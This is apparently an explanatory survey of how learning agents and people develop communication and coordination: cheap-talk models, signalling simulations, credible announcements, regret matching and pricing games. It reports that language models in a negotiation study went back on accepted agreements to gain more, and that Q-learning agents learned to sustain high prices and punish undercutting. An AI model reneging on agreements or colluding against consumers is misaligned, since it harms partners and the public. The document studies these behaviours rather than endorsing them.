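Condorelli and Furlan repeated the simulations with five learning rates, from 0.025 to 0.4, and five rates of decay in exploration. The slowest decay gave the agents about 3.2 million rounds to settle, compared with 200,000 for the fastest. More exploration always made the agents more likely to reach an equilibrium and brought them closer to the most informative one. Intermediate learning rates worked best, probably because a high rate makes estimates jump with each new payoff, while a low one leaves them out of date when exploration ends.

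When Condorelli and Furlan made low states more likely than high ones, the receiver sometimes earned less than it would have by ignoring the messages, while the sender earned more than under babbling. They could not explain this result. The receiver could not do this badly in an exact equilibrium, because it can always ignore the messages, so in this case learning seems to have left it open to manipulation.

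Condorelli and Furlan also say that their learners match human behaviour better than equilibrium theory does, because people in experiments tend to communicate slightly less than the most informative equilibrium allows. This comparison is doubtful because one of the two experiments they cite, by Cai and Wang, has "overcommunication" in its title.

### A learner and a listener who keeps up

Algorithms often advise people who can work out how the algorithm behaves, as when a rental platform suggests prices to its hosts. In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), only the sender learns. It keeps a table of estimates and chooses messages by softmax, with a small amount of exploration that never stops. The receiver knows the sender's current strategy, including how much it explores, and always chooses the best action given the message.

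When there is no bias, babbling breaks down quickly. Suppose the sender happens to use one message slightly more often in state 0.2 than in other states. The receiver's action after that message shifts towards 0.2, which makes the message more rewarding in that state and less rewarding in distant ones. The sender then uses the message more selectively, and the receiver's action shifts further towards 0.2.

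But the sender does not usually learn to reveal everything. Suppose there are 21 states spaced 0.05 apart, and the sender reports the truth 90% of the time and picks a message at random otherwise. The receiver allows for this by shifting its action slightly from the reported state toward the average state, 0.5. It chooses 0.095 after the message for 0.05, and 0.05 after the message for 0. In state 0.05, the sender therefore does better by sending the message for 0. As a result, states near the two ends come to share messages, and they can continue to do so after most of the exploration has stopped.

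The loss is small. Calvano and colleagues prove that any stable outcome in the 21-state game scores at least 0.98 on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. Scores were between 0.980 and 0.995 in 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, and between 0.985 and 0.997 in another 1,000 that started from full revelation, so learning made a perfect code slightly worse. When exploration faded very slowly, however, the sender almost always reached full revelation.

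When the sender has a bias, its strategy never settles. Calvano and colleagues prove that once the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states, the probability of settling near any of the Crawford-Sobel equilibria is zero. In their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states shared messages while the code for the lower states kept changing. In each of the lower states, the sender learned to exaggerate by using the message for a higher state. The receiver then adjusted its interpretation, and the sender moved up again. Eventually only random exploration produced the message for the lowest state. The receiver took that message to mean an average state, so the sender began to use it for states near the middle, and the cycle continued.

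Although the meanings kept changing, the receiver could follow them. Both agents earned more on average than in the best Crawford-Sobel equilibrium.

In both studies, learners develop informative messages from an uninformative start, but the results diverge when the sender's and receiver's interests differ. Condorelli and Furlan's agents settle near an equilibrium and communicate no more than it allows, while the sender in *The Algorithmic Advantage* keeps changing its code and does better than it would in any equilibrium. Letting exploration fade more slowly helped Condorelli and Furlan's agents reach better equilibria, but it eventually lowered the payoff of Calvano and colleagues' sender when interests differed.

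The most obvious explanation is how quickly the receiver adapts. In one study it learns at the same speed as the sender, and in the other it adjusts at once. But the studies also differ in the number of states and in whether exploration stops completely, and neither isolates the effect of these differences. Calvano and colleagues found similar results with a receiver that learned faster than the sender. They expect a slower learner to receive less information, but did not test this.

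### Interests, messages and partners

According to Condorelli and Furlan's review of earlier work, several groups found in 2016 and 2017 that neural networks learned to communicate when they shared a goal. When the networks' interests conflicted, they mostly did not. In 2021, however, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that networks communicated despite some bias in a Crawford-Sobel game with states and actions placed on a circle. Nobody had worked out the equilibria of that game, so nobody could say whether the networks communicated as much as theory allows. Condorelli and Furlan's simpler agents made that comparison possible.

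The agents also need enough messages. When Condorelli and Furlan reduced the number from six to three, the agents tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium that three messages could support. With nine messages, they learned to avoid the extra ones and communicated about as well as with six, but took longer to learn. In Argiento and colleagues' simulations of the signalling game with two states and three messages, however, Roth-Erev learners usually kept using the third message as a synonym.

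A code also has to survive changes of partner. Suppose a sender whose urns favour one code by a hundred to one meets a new receiver whose urns favour neither code. They succeed only half the time at first, but the sender's messages are consistent, so the receiver is very likely to learn the old code. If both agents are replaced at once, the code is lost. Condorelli and Furlan interpret their pair of learners as a large population interacting anonymously, but they did not simulate such a population.

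Agreement can be harder to reach in a population than between two agents. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) simulates many urn learners who exchange words. If agents choose each word in proportion to its number of balls, as in the two-agent game, they typically agree slowly and sometimes never do. The result depends on how strongly past success affects choice. In a single urn, raising the number of balls of each colour to a power greater than 1 before calculating the probabilities causes one colour to take over, while a power below 1 leads to equal numbers.

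People can develop a shared code even when their partners change, at least in a small group. Meidinger (2018), in *Cooperation and evolution of meaning in senders-receivers games*, describes an experiment that Andreas Blume and colleagues ran in 1998 with six senders and six receivers. Players kept their roles but met a randomly chosen partner each period, and both partners earned 700 if the receiver's action fitted the sender's private information. The experimenters scrambled the message labels so that players could not rely on familiar meanings. The players still developed a shared code, though slowly.

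Meidinger also explains why a sender may learn less from each round than a receiver does. A receiver that chose the wrong act can see that the other act would have earned a payoff, but a sender that sent A does not know how the receiver would have responded to B, so it cannot calculate its regret for not sending B. It can find out only by sending B in a later round, and if it has a new partner by then, the response may be different.

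## Talking about intended play before acting

Messages can also be useful when agents have no facts to report. In the Battle of the Sexes, both agents know all the payoffs, and each is uncertain only about what the other will do. A message such as "I will play C" states an intention. The message isn't binding, so it helps only if the listener believes it, or at least treats it as a reason to expect one action rather than another.

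### Two announcements and a fallback

Farrell studied this in 1987 with two firms deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only one. Both announce "In" or "Out" at the same time. If one says "In" and the other "Out", each does what it announced. Otherwise they ignore the announcements and play the mixed equilibrium.

In the running example, the agents announce C or D. If the announcements match, they play that action, and if not, they fall back on the mixed equilibrium and earn 2.25 each. Suppose each agent announces its own favourite with probability p. Agent 1 then expects to earn

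- 9(1 − p) + 2.25p from announcing C
- 3p + 2.25(1 − p) from announcing D.

These are equal when p = 0.9, so each agent announces its favourite nine times out of ten and earns 2.925 on average. The announcements match only 18% of the time. Together with chance matches in the fallback, this raises the probability that the agents choose the same action from 37.5% to 48.75%.

If conflicting announcements instead lead to another round of talk, agents can insist even more in the first round. With two rounds, each names its favourite 98.8% of the time at first and earns 2.999. With more rounds, the payoff approaches 3 but never passes it, and the agents still fail to match about half the time. Farrell and Rabin describe a general result by Rabin from 1994 that explains this limit. With enough rounds of talk, an agent in any plausible equilibrium expects at least what it would get in the other's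 favourite equilibrium, because it can always give in. In Farrell's scheme, this minimum is also the most an agent can expect.

Long conversations therefore achieve less the more the agents' interests conflict. If a match gave one agent a payoff of 9 and the other 8, the same calculation implies that they would match about 94% of the time. Farrell concludes that even a small conflict prevents talk from achieving complete coordination.

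The entry game assumes that a firm gains by staying out if its rival enters. Rasmusen (2001) points out in *Notes on Item 30* that this assumption is special, because a firm that stays out would normally earn nothing whatever its rival did. Firms would then have no reason to announce "Out", so both would always announce "In" and the talk would be useless.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) had people play the Battle of the Sexes once with each partner, with no messages, messages from one player only, or messages from both in one or three rounds. Players reached an equilibrium significantly more often when they could communicate. Communication worked best when only one player could speak, which makes sense because a lone speaker can name their favourite equilibrium without being contradicted. Conflict was more common when both could speak, although a single round of messages still helped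 somewhat. Farrell and Rabin suggest that a rigid social convention may serve people better than talk if it is unclear who controls the conversation.

Farrell's scheme also assumes that players treat matching announcements as an agreement. Crawford (2017), in *Let's talk it over*, reconsiders this assumption using level-k thinking, in which players reason about each other only a few steps ahead instead of playing an equilibrium. The analysis partly supports Farrell and Rabin's assumptions about how players use language.

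### Making a coin toss out of words

The agents would do much better if they stopped arguing for their favourites and simulated a coin toss, as in the odd-or-even game described earlier. They could each announce 0 or 1 at random, at the same moment, then play C if the bits are equal and D if they differ. If one agent picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, the bits are equal half the time whatever the other announces. Each agent earns 6 on average, as with the fair coin.

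Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. Larger numbers allow other odds. If each agent names a digit from 0 to 9 and they play C when the last digit of the sum is below 7, they play C 70% of the time. But the agents must speak at the same time, because if agent 2 hears agent 1's bit first, it can always answer with the other bit and get D.

A lottery of this kind gives an agent a reason to speak even when it has nothing to report. In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) study games in which one side knows more than the other. They find that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, and they use joint lotteries as one of the tools in their analysis.

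Farrell and Rabin doubt that ordinary people will settle on a fair lottery, and expect each person to argue for their favourite outcome instead. Learners that start with no conventions would also seldom find a fair lottery by chance. Suppose two learners send random bits, keep separate estimates for each of the four possible pairs of bits, and are equally likely to settle on C or D for each pair. Only two of the 16 possible results are fair lotteries. In seven others, agent 1 has a bit that always leads to C, so it can learn to send that bit every time. In the remaining seven, agent 2 has a bit that always leads to D and can learn to do the same.

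### What two agents cannot arrange in public

When two agents talk openly, both hear the same things, so the limit on public sunspots applies to them too, and their average payoffs must be an average of Nash payoffs. In Chicken, talk therefore cannot give both drivers the 6⅓ that private recommendations can, because those rely on each driver being unsure what the other was told.

This argument assumes that both agents understand every message and that each knows the other does. If one may not have understood a message, a public conversation can leave them with different information, and the limit may no longer apply.

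Two drivers could also get past the limit by using sealed notes. They prepare three large envelopes, one for each of the red, white and blue cards described earlier, and in each they put a sealed note for each driver containing that driver's instruction for the card. They shuffle the envelopes, pick one, and each open only their own note. This earns each driver 6⅓, but it relies on the sealed notes rather than talk to keep the instructions private. In 1998 Elchanan Ben-Porath showed that "cheap" procedures before play can widen the set of equilibrium outcomes without a mediator. *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* describes a device that receives a private input from each player and makes a single public announcement. Each player decodes the announcement with their own input, so it can give them different instructions.

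With more agents, some can talk without the others hearing. A third person could draw the card and whisper to each driver, but might lie if they had a stake in the outcome. Imre Bárány proved in 1992 that four or more players can reproduce essentially any correlated equilibrium through conversation alone. Françoise Forges proved a similar result in 1990 for games in which players have private information. The general idea is to divide the mediator's job so that no single player controls the draw or knows its full result, and to have players check one another's messages.

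Bárány's result left open whether players would still carry out their part after someone had broken the rules. Dino Gerardi dealt with this for five or more players in 2004, and Laclau, Vida and Azacis (2024) extended the result to four in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*. These theorems show that players would have no reason to abandon such a procedure. They do not address whether learners could discover one, and discovery seems unlikely because the procedures are so elaborate.

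### When to believe a stated intention

Farrell and Rabin set out two conditions for a credible message about future play.

- **Self-committing:** if the listener believes the message, the speaker wants to do what it said.
- **Self-signalling:** the speaker wants the listener to believe the message only if it is going to do what it said.

In the Battle of the Sexes, "I will play C" meets both conditions. If agent 2 believes the message and plays C, agent 1 wants to play C too. If agent 1 were planning to play D, it would not want agent 2 to believe the message, because they would then fail to match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "I will cooperate" meets neither condition. The speaker does better by defecting whether or not the listener believes the message, and wants the listener to cooperate whatever the speaker plans to do.

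Aumann argued in 1990 that a message could be self-committing and still be worthless. The example was a Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch rabbits alone. Farrell and Rabin give these payoffs:

| | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1 hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunter 1 hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The game has two equilibria, one where both hunters hunt stag and one where both hunt rabbits. Hunting stag together is better for both but much riskier, since stag is worth hunting only if the other hunter will do the same with probability at least 7/8. The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing. It is not self-signalling, because even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits wants the other to hunt stag, which raises its own payoff from 7 to 8. A hunter would therefore send the same message whatever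 it planned to do, and Aumann concluded that the message gives no information about the plan.

Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. One reason is that a hunter would rarely gain from lying. A hunter who expects the other to believe the message gets 9 by hunting stag and only 8 by hunting rabbits, so has no reason to lie. A hunter who expects disbelief may plan to hunt rabbits, but also expects to gain nothing from the message. Lying helps only a hunter who committed to rabbits before speaking.

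This suggests that it should matter whether players talk before or after they choose. Gary Charness tested Aumann's objection with one-way messages in *Pre-play Communications and Credibility*. McDaniel (2011), in *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, reports that Charness's subjects coordinated better when senders sent their message before choosing an action than after. Schlag and Vida (2015) also distinguish talk about future plans from talk about past actions in their theory. They assume that listeners believe messages whenever possible, and say their predictions for Aumann's game confirm the longstanding intuition about it.

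The experimental evidence only partly fits the two conditions. McDaniel describes a 2001 experiment by Clark and colleagues in which talk did little to help people reach the better outcome in a game like Aumann's, which supports Aumann. But when Clark and colleagues changed the payoffs so that a player no longer had a reason to mislead the other, subjects still did not coordinate on the better outcome, and many used their messages to agree on the worse one.

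McDaniel's own experiment added uncertainty about the game. Two players each decided whether to enter a market, and their decision was sometimes a Prisoner's Dilemma and sometimes a Stag Hunt. One player knew which game it was, while the other had only a hint that was right 70% of the time. In some treatments, the informed player could announce a plan. In the Stag Hunt, staying out together paid 4 each, entering together paid 2 each, and staying out alone paid nothing. Entering alone paid 3 in one version of the Stag Hunt and 1 in the other.

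Talk helped the informed player only when entering alone paid 1. The self-signalling condition would predict this for the Stag Hunt on its own, because a player who intends to enter would then prefer the other to enter too. However, lowering the payoff for entering alone from 3 to 1 also made staying out less risky. To stay out, a player needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will do the same when the payoff is 3, but only 40% sure when it is 1. The experiment cannot separate the effects of credibility and risk, and McDaniel notes that earlier experiments consistently found people very responsive to risk. Subjects also kept the same partner for 16 rounds, which McDaniel says probably made talk look more useful than it would be with changing partners.

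Invitations to collude have the same weakness as Aumann's message. Farrell and Rabin consider a firm that proposes to its rival that they both cut output as long as neither cheats. The firm would like its rival to cut output even if it does not intend to cut its own. Experiments generally support the legal view that competitors should not discuss prices, however, so Farrell and Rabin do not infer that such talk is harmless.

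### Secret handshakes and mimics

In a population of copiers, strategies that use messages well spread without anyone having to judge whether a message is believable. Suppose everyone in a large population hunts rabbits, ignores all messages and earns 7. A few newcomers send an unfamiliar signal, hunt stag with anyone who also sends it, and hunt rabbits with everyone else. They earn 7 against the old population and 9 against one another, so they do better on average and their share grows until everyone sends the signal and hunts stag. Arthur Robson described this route in 1990 and called the signal a secret handshake.

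The newcomers need a signal that the old population does not use and does not react badly to. In a simple matching game, residents who normally play B might respond to an unfamiliar signal with A, and a newcomer who expects B would then get nothing. But because nobody sends the signal, the residents' response to it does not affect their payoffs, so that response can drift until a handshake becomes possible. Karl Wärneryd used similar reasoning in 1993 to argue that talk makes inefficient conventions unstable when agents have the same interests.

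A handshake is also open to mimics, which send the signal and then act selfishly. In the Stag Hunt, a mimic that hunts rabbits earns 8 from a partner who falls for the signal, but partners who both hunt stag earn 9 each. If m is the share of mimics among those who send the signal, the two strategies earn the following when they meet another sender:

- honest sender: 9(1 − m)
- mimic: 8(1 − m) + 7m.

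The honest senders do better as long as mimics make up less than one-eighth of all senders, so a few mimics die out.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mimics, which send the signal but defect, always displace honest senders. With the payoffs used earlier, members of a population that never cooperates earn 1 each. Newcomers with a secret handshake earn 2 from one another, so they spread at first. But a mimic earns 6 from an honest sender, which gets 0. Mimics earn more than honest senders however common they are, so they multiply until the signal no longer predicts cooperation. Another unused signal can then start the process again.

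In *Cheap Talk, Reinforcement Learning, and the Emergence of Cooperation* (2015), J. McKenzie Alexander modelled reinforcement learners on a social network who could send costless signals. A population that began by defecting could reach mutual cooperation, provided that the learners discounted past payoffs. One plausible reason is that learners who never discount keep weighing all the payoffs they earned from defecting, so a new signal has little influence on them. Discounting would also help learners stop trusting a signal once others begin to abuse it.

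### Cooperation that keeps collapsing and recovering

In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when new strategies keep appearing. Their agents play a donation game, a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent that cooperates gives up c and its partner gains a larger benefit b. Before acting, each agent either sends a cooperative signal or stays silent. A strategy specifies whether to signal, what to do if the partner signals and what to do if the partner is silent, so there are eight strategies. Each strategy also carries a reasoning cost, except for always signalling and cooperating, and always staying silent and defecting.

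The simulations place 2,500 agents on networks, with about four neighbours each. When an agent updates its strategy, it usually picks a random neighbour and copies its strategy with a probability that rises with the neighbour's payoff advantage. With probability μ, it instead explores by adopting one of the eight strategies at random. This exploration does not represent mistakes in reading a message or acting on it.

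Across a range of costs and benefits, agents cooperated most when μ was about 0.001. Four strategies then take turns on top:

| Strategy | Signals? | If the partner signals | If the partner is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent defector | No | Defects | Defects |
| Conditional cooperator | Yes | Cooperates | Defects |
| Unconditional cooperator | Yes | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Specious cooperator | No | Defects | Cooperates |

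Conditional cooperators invade the silent defectors using what is in effect a secret handshake. Once they are common, unconditional cooperators replace them, because they cooperate just as well and have no payoff deducted for reasoning. But unconditional cooperators no longer check for the signal, so specious cooperators can exploit them while cooperating with one another. Silent defectors then exploit the specious cooperators, and the cycle repeats.

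The strategy that ends cooperation here does not fake the signal. The eight strategies include a true mimic, which signals and then defects, but it never dominates. Song and colleagues suggest that a moderate reasoning cost limits such strategies.

In runs that started with only silent defectors, agents remained stuck in defection at μ = 0.00001. At 0.0001, large waves of cooperation were separated by long periods of defection. At 0.01 and above, random changes broke up groups of cooperators before they could grow. A rate of 0.001 shortened the periods of defection while leaving the groups intact.

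The best exploration rate was similar on three kinds of regular network, but the result depends heavily on agents having neighbours. When anyone could meet anyone, cooperation failed completely without exploration and barely rose with it. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, agents cooperated almost perfectly without exploration, and exploration only reduced cooperation. The dilemmas were also fairly mild, since even in the hardest the benefit of cooperation was more than four times its cost. Song and colleagues varied how much agents explored, not whether they could signal, so these comparisons do not measure how much talk contributed to cooperation.

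### Telling each other what you prefer

People often talk because they do not know each other's preferences. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2022) extends the secret handshake to this case. Two agents exchange messages, and then each chooses L or R. Each agent has a number u between 0 and 1 that only it knows. It earns u if both choose R, 1 − u if both choose L, and nothing if their choices differ.

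Talk does not remove any of the old equilibria here, since agents can always babble. Heller and Kuzmics therefore look for equilibria that are communication-proof, meaning that after the agents have talked, no further talk could lead them to another equilibrium that is better for both. They prove that an equilibrium is communication-proof exactly when the agents never fail to match, choose the action they both prefer whenever there is one, and reveal which action they prefer but not how strongly.

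Agents who reveal which outcome they prefer without saying how strongly may choose the one with the lower total payoff. Suppose one agent has u = 0.9 and the other has u = 0.45. R would give them 1.35 in total and L only 0.65, but each knows only that the other disagrees. If they settle the matter by a fixed rule or a joint lottery, they could end up with L. However, if claiming to care strongly could sway the outcome, an agent who cared only slightly would also have a reason to claim it.

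A single bit from each agent is enough for this, and real messages can be about that small. Heller and Kuzmics cite the 1997 regional auctions of radio spectrum in the United States, where firms colluded by using the last digits of their bids to show which regions they wanted. Pedestrians who meet face to face do something similar with a glance or a slight movement to one side.

By this standard, the fallback in Farrell's scheme would not last. After conflicting announcements, both agents expect 2.25, but either match would give one of them 9 and the other 3. Farrell assumes that once the talking stops, agents who have just disagreed cannot reach an agreement that is better for both, whereas communication-proofness assumes that they always can. The second assumption seems more reasonable for people with time to negotiate than for learners that must first discover what a compromise would be.

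In the *Extended Version* (2021), Heller and Kuzmics describe two qualifications. The main proof requires at least four possible messages, or only two if agents who renegotiate can talk for two rounds or watch a binary sunspot. And if some agents have preferences like those in the Stag Hunt, where the better outcome is also the riskier one, agents can still mismatch in a communication-proof equilibrium.

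### Language models that negotiate

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, already share a language, so they can discuss their plans without first developing a code. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tested how well Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash do this.

In each round, two models share a limited supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each has private projects that need particular combinations of resources and earn points when completed. The models exchange up to five messages each and then submit their purchases simultaneously. If their combined requests exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing. The main experiment had 720 games of four rounds, with every pairing of the three models. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that each model could solve on its own when given full information.

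They measured conflict by comparing the highest possible joint score with the sum of what each model could earn if it had the resources to itself. To measure the value of talk, they also ran games without messages, in which each model played only against a copy of itself. Joint efficiency in the table is the pair's joint score as a share of the highest possible joint score.

| Best joint score, relative to separate bests | Joint efficiency without talk | Joint efficiency with talk | Rounds within supply without talk | Rounds within supply with talk |
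|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (strong conflict) | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 80% | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 100% (no conflict) | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Talk helped even when the models' interests did not conflict, because each model often had several equally good plans, and some were incompatible with its partner's plan. When their interests conflicted strongly, talk more than tripled joint efficiency, but the pairs still reached the best joint score in only 33% of rounds.

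Many failures came after an apparent agreement. Across the main experiment, the models asked for too much in 15.7% of rounds. Yao and colleagues used a language model to label the transcripts, and it labelled 41.7% of those rounds as containing an abandoned agreement. Sometimes a model proposed a split and then, in its private reasoning, worked out its purchase from scratch without mentioning the proposal. In other cases, a model went back on an accepted plan after noticing an option that would earn it more.

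These two kinds of failure differ in what they imply about credibility. If an agreed split uses up the supply, taking more than agreed leaves both sides with nothing, so a promise to keep to the split is self-committing. A model that breaks this promise has failed to act on what it said. If the split leaves something over, or if a model expects the other to take less, it could gain by breaking the promise. Yao and colleagues leave the task of separating breakdowns in understanding from rational defection to future work.

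The models in this game also have to use talk both to learn about each other's projects and to settle on a plan. To separate the two tasks, Yao and colleagues showed one pair of models, GPT-5 mini and Qwen, both sets of projects before they talked. Over 120 games, joint efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, and the share of rounds in which they asked for too much fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. However, they did not reach the best joint score any more often, and they still abandoned agreements in 13.8% of rounds, down from 14.8%. The rate at which they repeated a poor allocation they could have improved rose from 23.1% to 46.7%. Knowing each other's projects therefore prevented some clashes but did little to help the models find the best plan or keep their agreements.

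Under conflict, the models could also have agreed to take turns at getting the larger reward, but they rarely did so. In games where the projects stayed the same, the higher earner changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3% of the time, and a pair kept alternating for all four rounds in only 2.2% of cases. Pairs of different models sometimes did better than pairs of copies. Under strong conflict, Claude and GPT-5 mini achieved 79.8% of the best joint score together, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% when each played a copy of itself. Yao and colleagues think that differences in behaviour may help when interests conflict, which would fit the difficulty identical agents have in deciding which should yield. They did not test pairs of people or flagship models, so the failures may not carry over to stronger models.

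## Coordination through the history of play, without signal or message

Agents that have met before share a record of their past play. The record doesn't affect payoffs, but each agent can base its next action on it and expect the other to do the same, much as they would with a shared coin flip. Unlike a coin flip, the record depends on the agents' own choices, so they first have to produce a pattern worth following.

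### How the first match supplies a label

Suppose two agents each press one of two buttons in every round. Each earns 1 if the buttons match and nothing otherwise, and both see the two choices afterwards. The buttons have no shared names, so the agents cannot agree on "the left one". *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) works out how agents who want the same thing should play repeated games of this kind.

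At first, the agents can only choose at random. A mismatch doesn't help them, because they will match next time only if exactly one of them changes buttons, and they can't tell from the record which one should. Until they match, each round has a 50% chance of a match, so the first match takes two rounds on average. After that, both agents can identify one pair of buttons as "the ones we just pressed". They can match forever by repeating those choices, or by alternating between them and the other pair.

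A third button makes the problem easier, as Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021) show in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*. If the agents' first choices differ, one button remains untried, and both can press it next. They match in the first round with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second, so they need 1⅔ rounds on average. With five buttons, a mismatch leaves three untried, so the agents need 2⅓ rounds on average and never more than three. With six or more, they match sooner on average if, instead of pressing untried buttons, each chooses at random between its own first choice and its partner's, which gives them a 50% chance of matching in every later round. With m buttons, they then need 3 − 2/m rounds on average, which is always less than three.

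With two buttons, repeating and alternating work equally well, and Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that choosing between them is another coordination problem. If one agent repeats while the other alternates, they press different buttons. A single match fits both patterns, so the agents can't use it to choose one. The objection doesn't apply with three buttons. Repeating is then the only way to be sure of another match, since the agents have no shared way to pick out either of the other two buttons.

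Goyal and Janssen make a similar objection to a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In that theorem, agents start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by the rules of probability. Their forecasts become accurate if, roughly speaking, their initial beliefs give some weight to what the partner will actually do. But an agent could start out believing that any run of the same action will probably end in the next round. Against a partner that always plays A, it would expect B every time and never match.

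Trial-and-error learners avoid these difficulties because their learning rule determines their choice. As in the earlier examples, Q-learners whose estimates start at zero choose at random until they match and then repeat. They follow Haller and Crawford's scheme without the reasoning behind it, and they succeed because both agents' learning rules favour repetition.

In the Battle of the Sexes, agents also care about which match comes first. According to *Breaking the Symmetry*, a slight conflict of interest often leaves a single best convention, which treats the agents equally and so makes them more likely to coordinate. For example, suppose each agent plays its favourite with probability p until the first match, and a payoff loses 10% of its value for each round of delay. If the agents repeat the first match forever, one gets 9 a round and the other gets 3, so both hold out for their favourite.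 In equilibrium, p is about 0.95 and the chance of matching in each round is only 9%. If they take turns after the first match, it matters much less whose favourite comes first. Each then plays its favourite 57% of the time until they match, and the chance of matching rises to 49%. The average payoff, adjusted for delay, rises from about 3.0 to 5.4.

### Learning from regret

Agents can also use the history of play to work out what they should have done. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), proposed a rule for this called regret matching. Each agent knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's past actions, but doesn't need to know anyone else's payoffs.

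Suppose an agent last played action j. For each alternative k, it looks back at every round in which it played j and calculates how much more it would have earned from k, assuming that its partner would have acted the same way. Its regret for not having played k is

R(j, k) = max{0, (1/t) Σ [u(k, y) − u(j, y)]},

where t is the number of rounds so far, the sum covers only the rounds in which the agent played j, and y is the partner's action in each of them. The agent switches to k with probability R(j, k)/μ and otherwise repeats j. The constant μ is large enough that the agent always has some chance of repeating.

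Take the Battle of the Sexes with μ = 20, and suppose that the agents begin by each playing their own favourite.

| Round | Actions | Agent 1's regret | Agent 2's regret | Chance that each agent switches next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D | 3 | 3 | 15% |
| 2 | C, D | 3 | 3 | 15% |
| 3 | C, C | 0 | 0 | 0% |

After the first round, each agent has earned nothing and would have earned 3 by switching. Both happen to repeat their actions in round 2, and agent 2 switches to C in round 3. Agent 1 would have gained 3 in each of the first two rounds by playing D, but it would have lost 9 in the third, so its regret drops to zero. Agent 2 has no regret about C because it has played C only once, and the agents coordinated that time. Neither agent switches again. If agent 1 had switched instead of agent 2, they would have settled on D.

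Old mismatches can keep the average regret high. If agent 1 reached its favourite outcome after ten mismatches instead of two, its regret would still be (30 − 9)/11, or about 1.9, and it would have nearly a 10% chance of abandoning that outcome immediately afterwards.

Agents need some chance of repeating an action despite some regret. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that if both agents always switched when they had any regret, a mismatched pair would swap actions every round and never match.

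In any game with finitely many agents and actions, if every agent follows the rule, then with probability 1 the long-run frequencies of joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. An agent's regret for playing C instead of D is exactly the amount by which the record violates the obedience inequality for the instruction to play C, with past frequencies in place of the mediator's probabilities. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that the regrets shrink to zero, so the violations do too.

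In the example, the frequencies after three rounds are 2/3 for (C, D) and 1/3 for (C, C). If a mediator drew actions with these probabilities, agent 2 would disobey an instruction to play D, because it would know that agent 1 was about to play C. The violation is 2 after three rounds and 6/t after t rounds if the agents keep playing C, so the frequencies approach an equilibrium but never reach it in a finite number of rounds.

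The theorem describes the record of play as a whole, not how the agents behave in any particular round. The frequencies need not converge. Unless they converge to a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, they must repeatedly leave the set of correlated equilibria, though by ever smaller amounts. They also need not approach a good equilibrium, since the set for Chicken includes the "bad" recommendations from the laboratory, which give players lower payoffs than independent mixing.

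The agents also do not need to know that their actions are correlated. Each considers only its own regrets, but both react to the same history, so the history serves as a coordinating device. In any one round, they still randomize separately.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had reached the same set another way in 1997. Their agents forecast what the others will do and choose the best reply to the forecast. The forecasts are calibrated, meaning that when an agent gives an action a 30% chance, the action occurs about 30% of the time. An agent plays C only when C is its best reply to its forecast. Because those forecasts are right on average, C is also its best reply to what happened on the occasions when it played C, as the obedience inequality requires.

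In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell adapted regret matching for agents who see only their own actions and payoffs. Such an agent can't calculate what it would have earned by playing D in a round when it played C, so it estimates this from rounds in which it played D, adjusting for how likely it was to choose each action at the time.

Regret matching can't sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the game's only correlated equilibrium is for both agents to defect. The frequency of any other outcome must therefore fall towards zero. Q-learners often behave differently, which has become important in the study of prices.

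### High prices and the threat of punishment

Two competing sellers would both earn more if both charged a high price, but each would gain by undercutting the other. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learners choosing quantities could sustain collusion even without memory of past play. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the best-known study of prices in 2020. Their Q-learners kept separate estimates for different past prices, so they could respond to what a rival had just charged. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish rivals that undercut them.

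An investment game from *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* can show how punishment removes the temptation. Two agents start each round with $2 and decide whether to invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally, whether or not they contributed. With g = 1.8, the payoffs are:

| | Agent 2 invests | Agent 2 keeps its money |
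|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 invests** | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| **Agent 1 keeps its money** | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since keeping the money earns 0.2 more whatever the other agent does. But suppose both agents remember the last round, and each invests if they both did the same thing in it and keeps its money otherwise. Game theorists call this strategy win-stay, lose-shift. An agent that deviates once by keeping its money gains 0.2 in that round. In the next round neither invests, so it earns 1.6 less than if both had invested, and then both return to investing. The agent gains overall only if it values the next round less than one-eighth as much as the present one.

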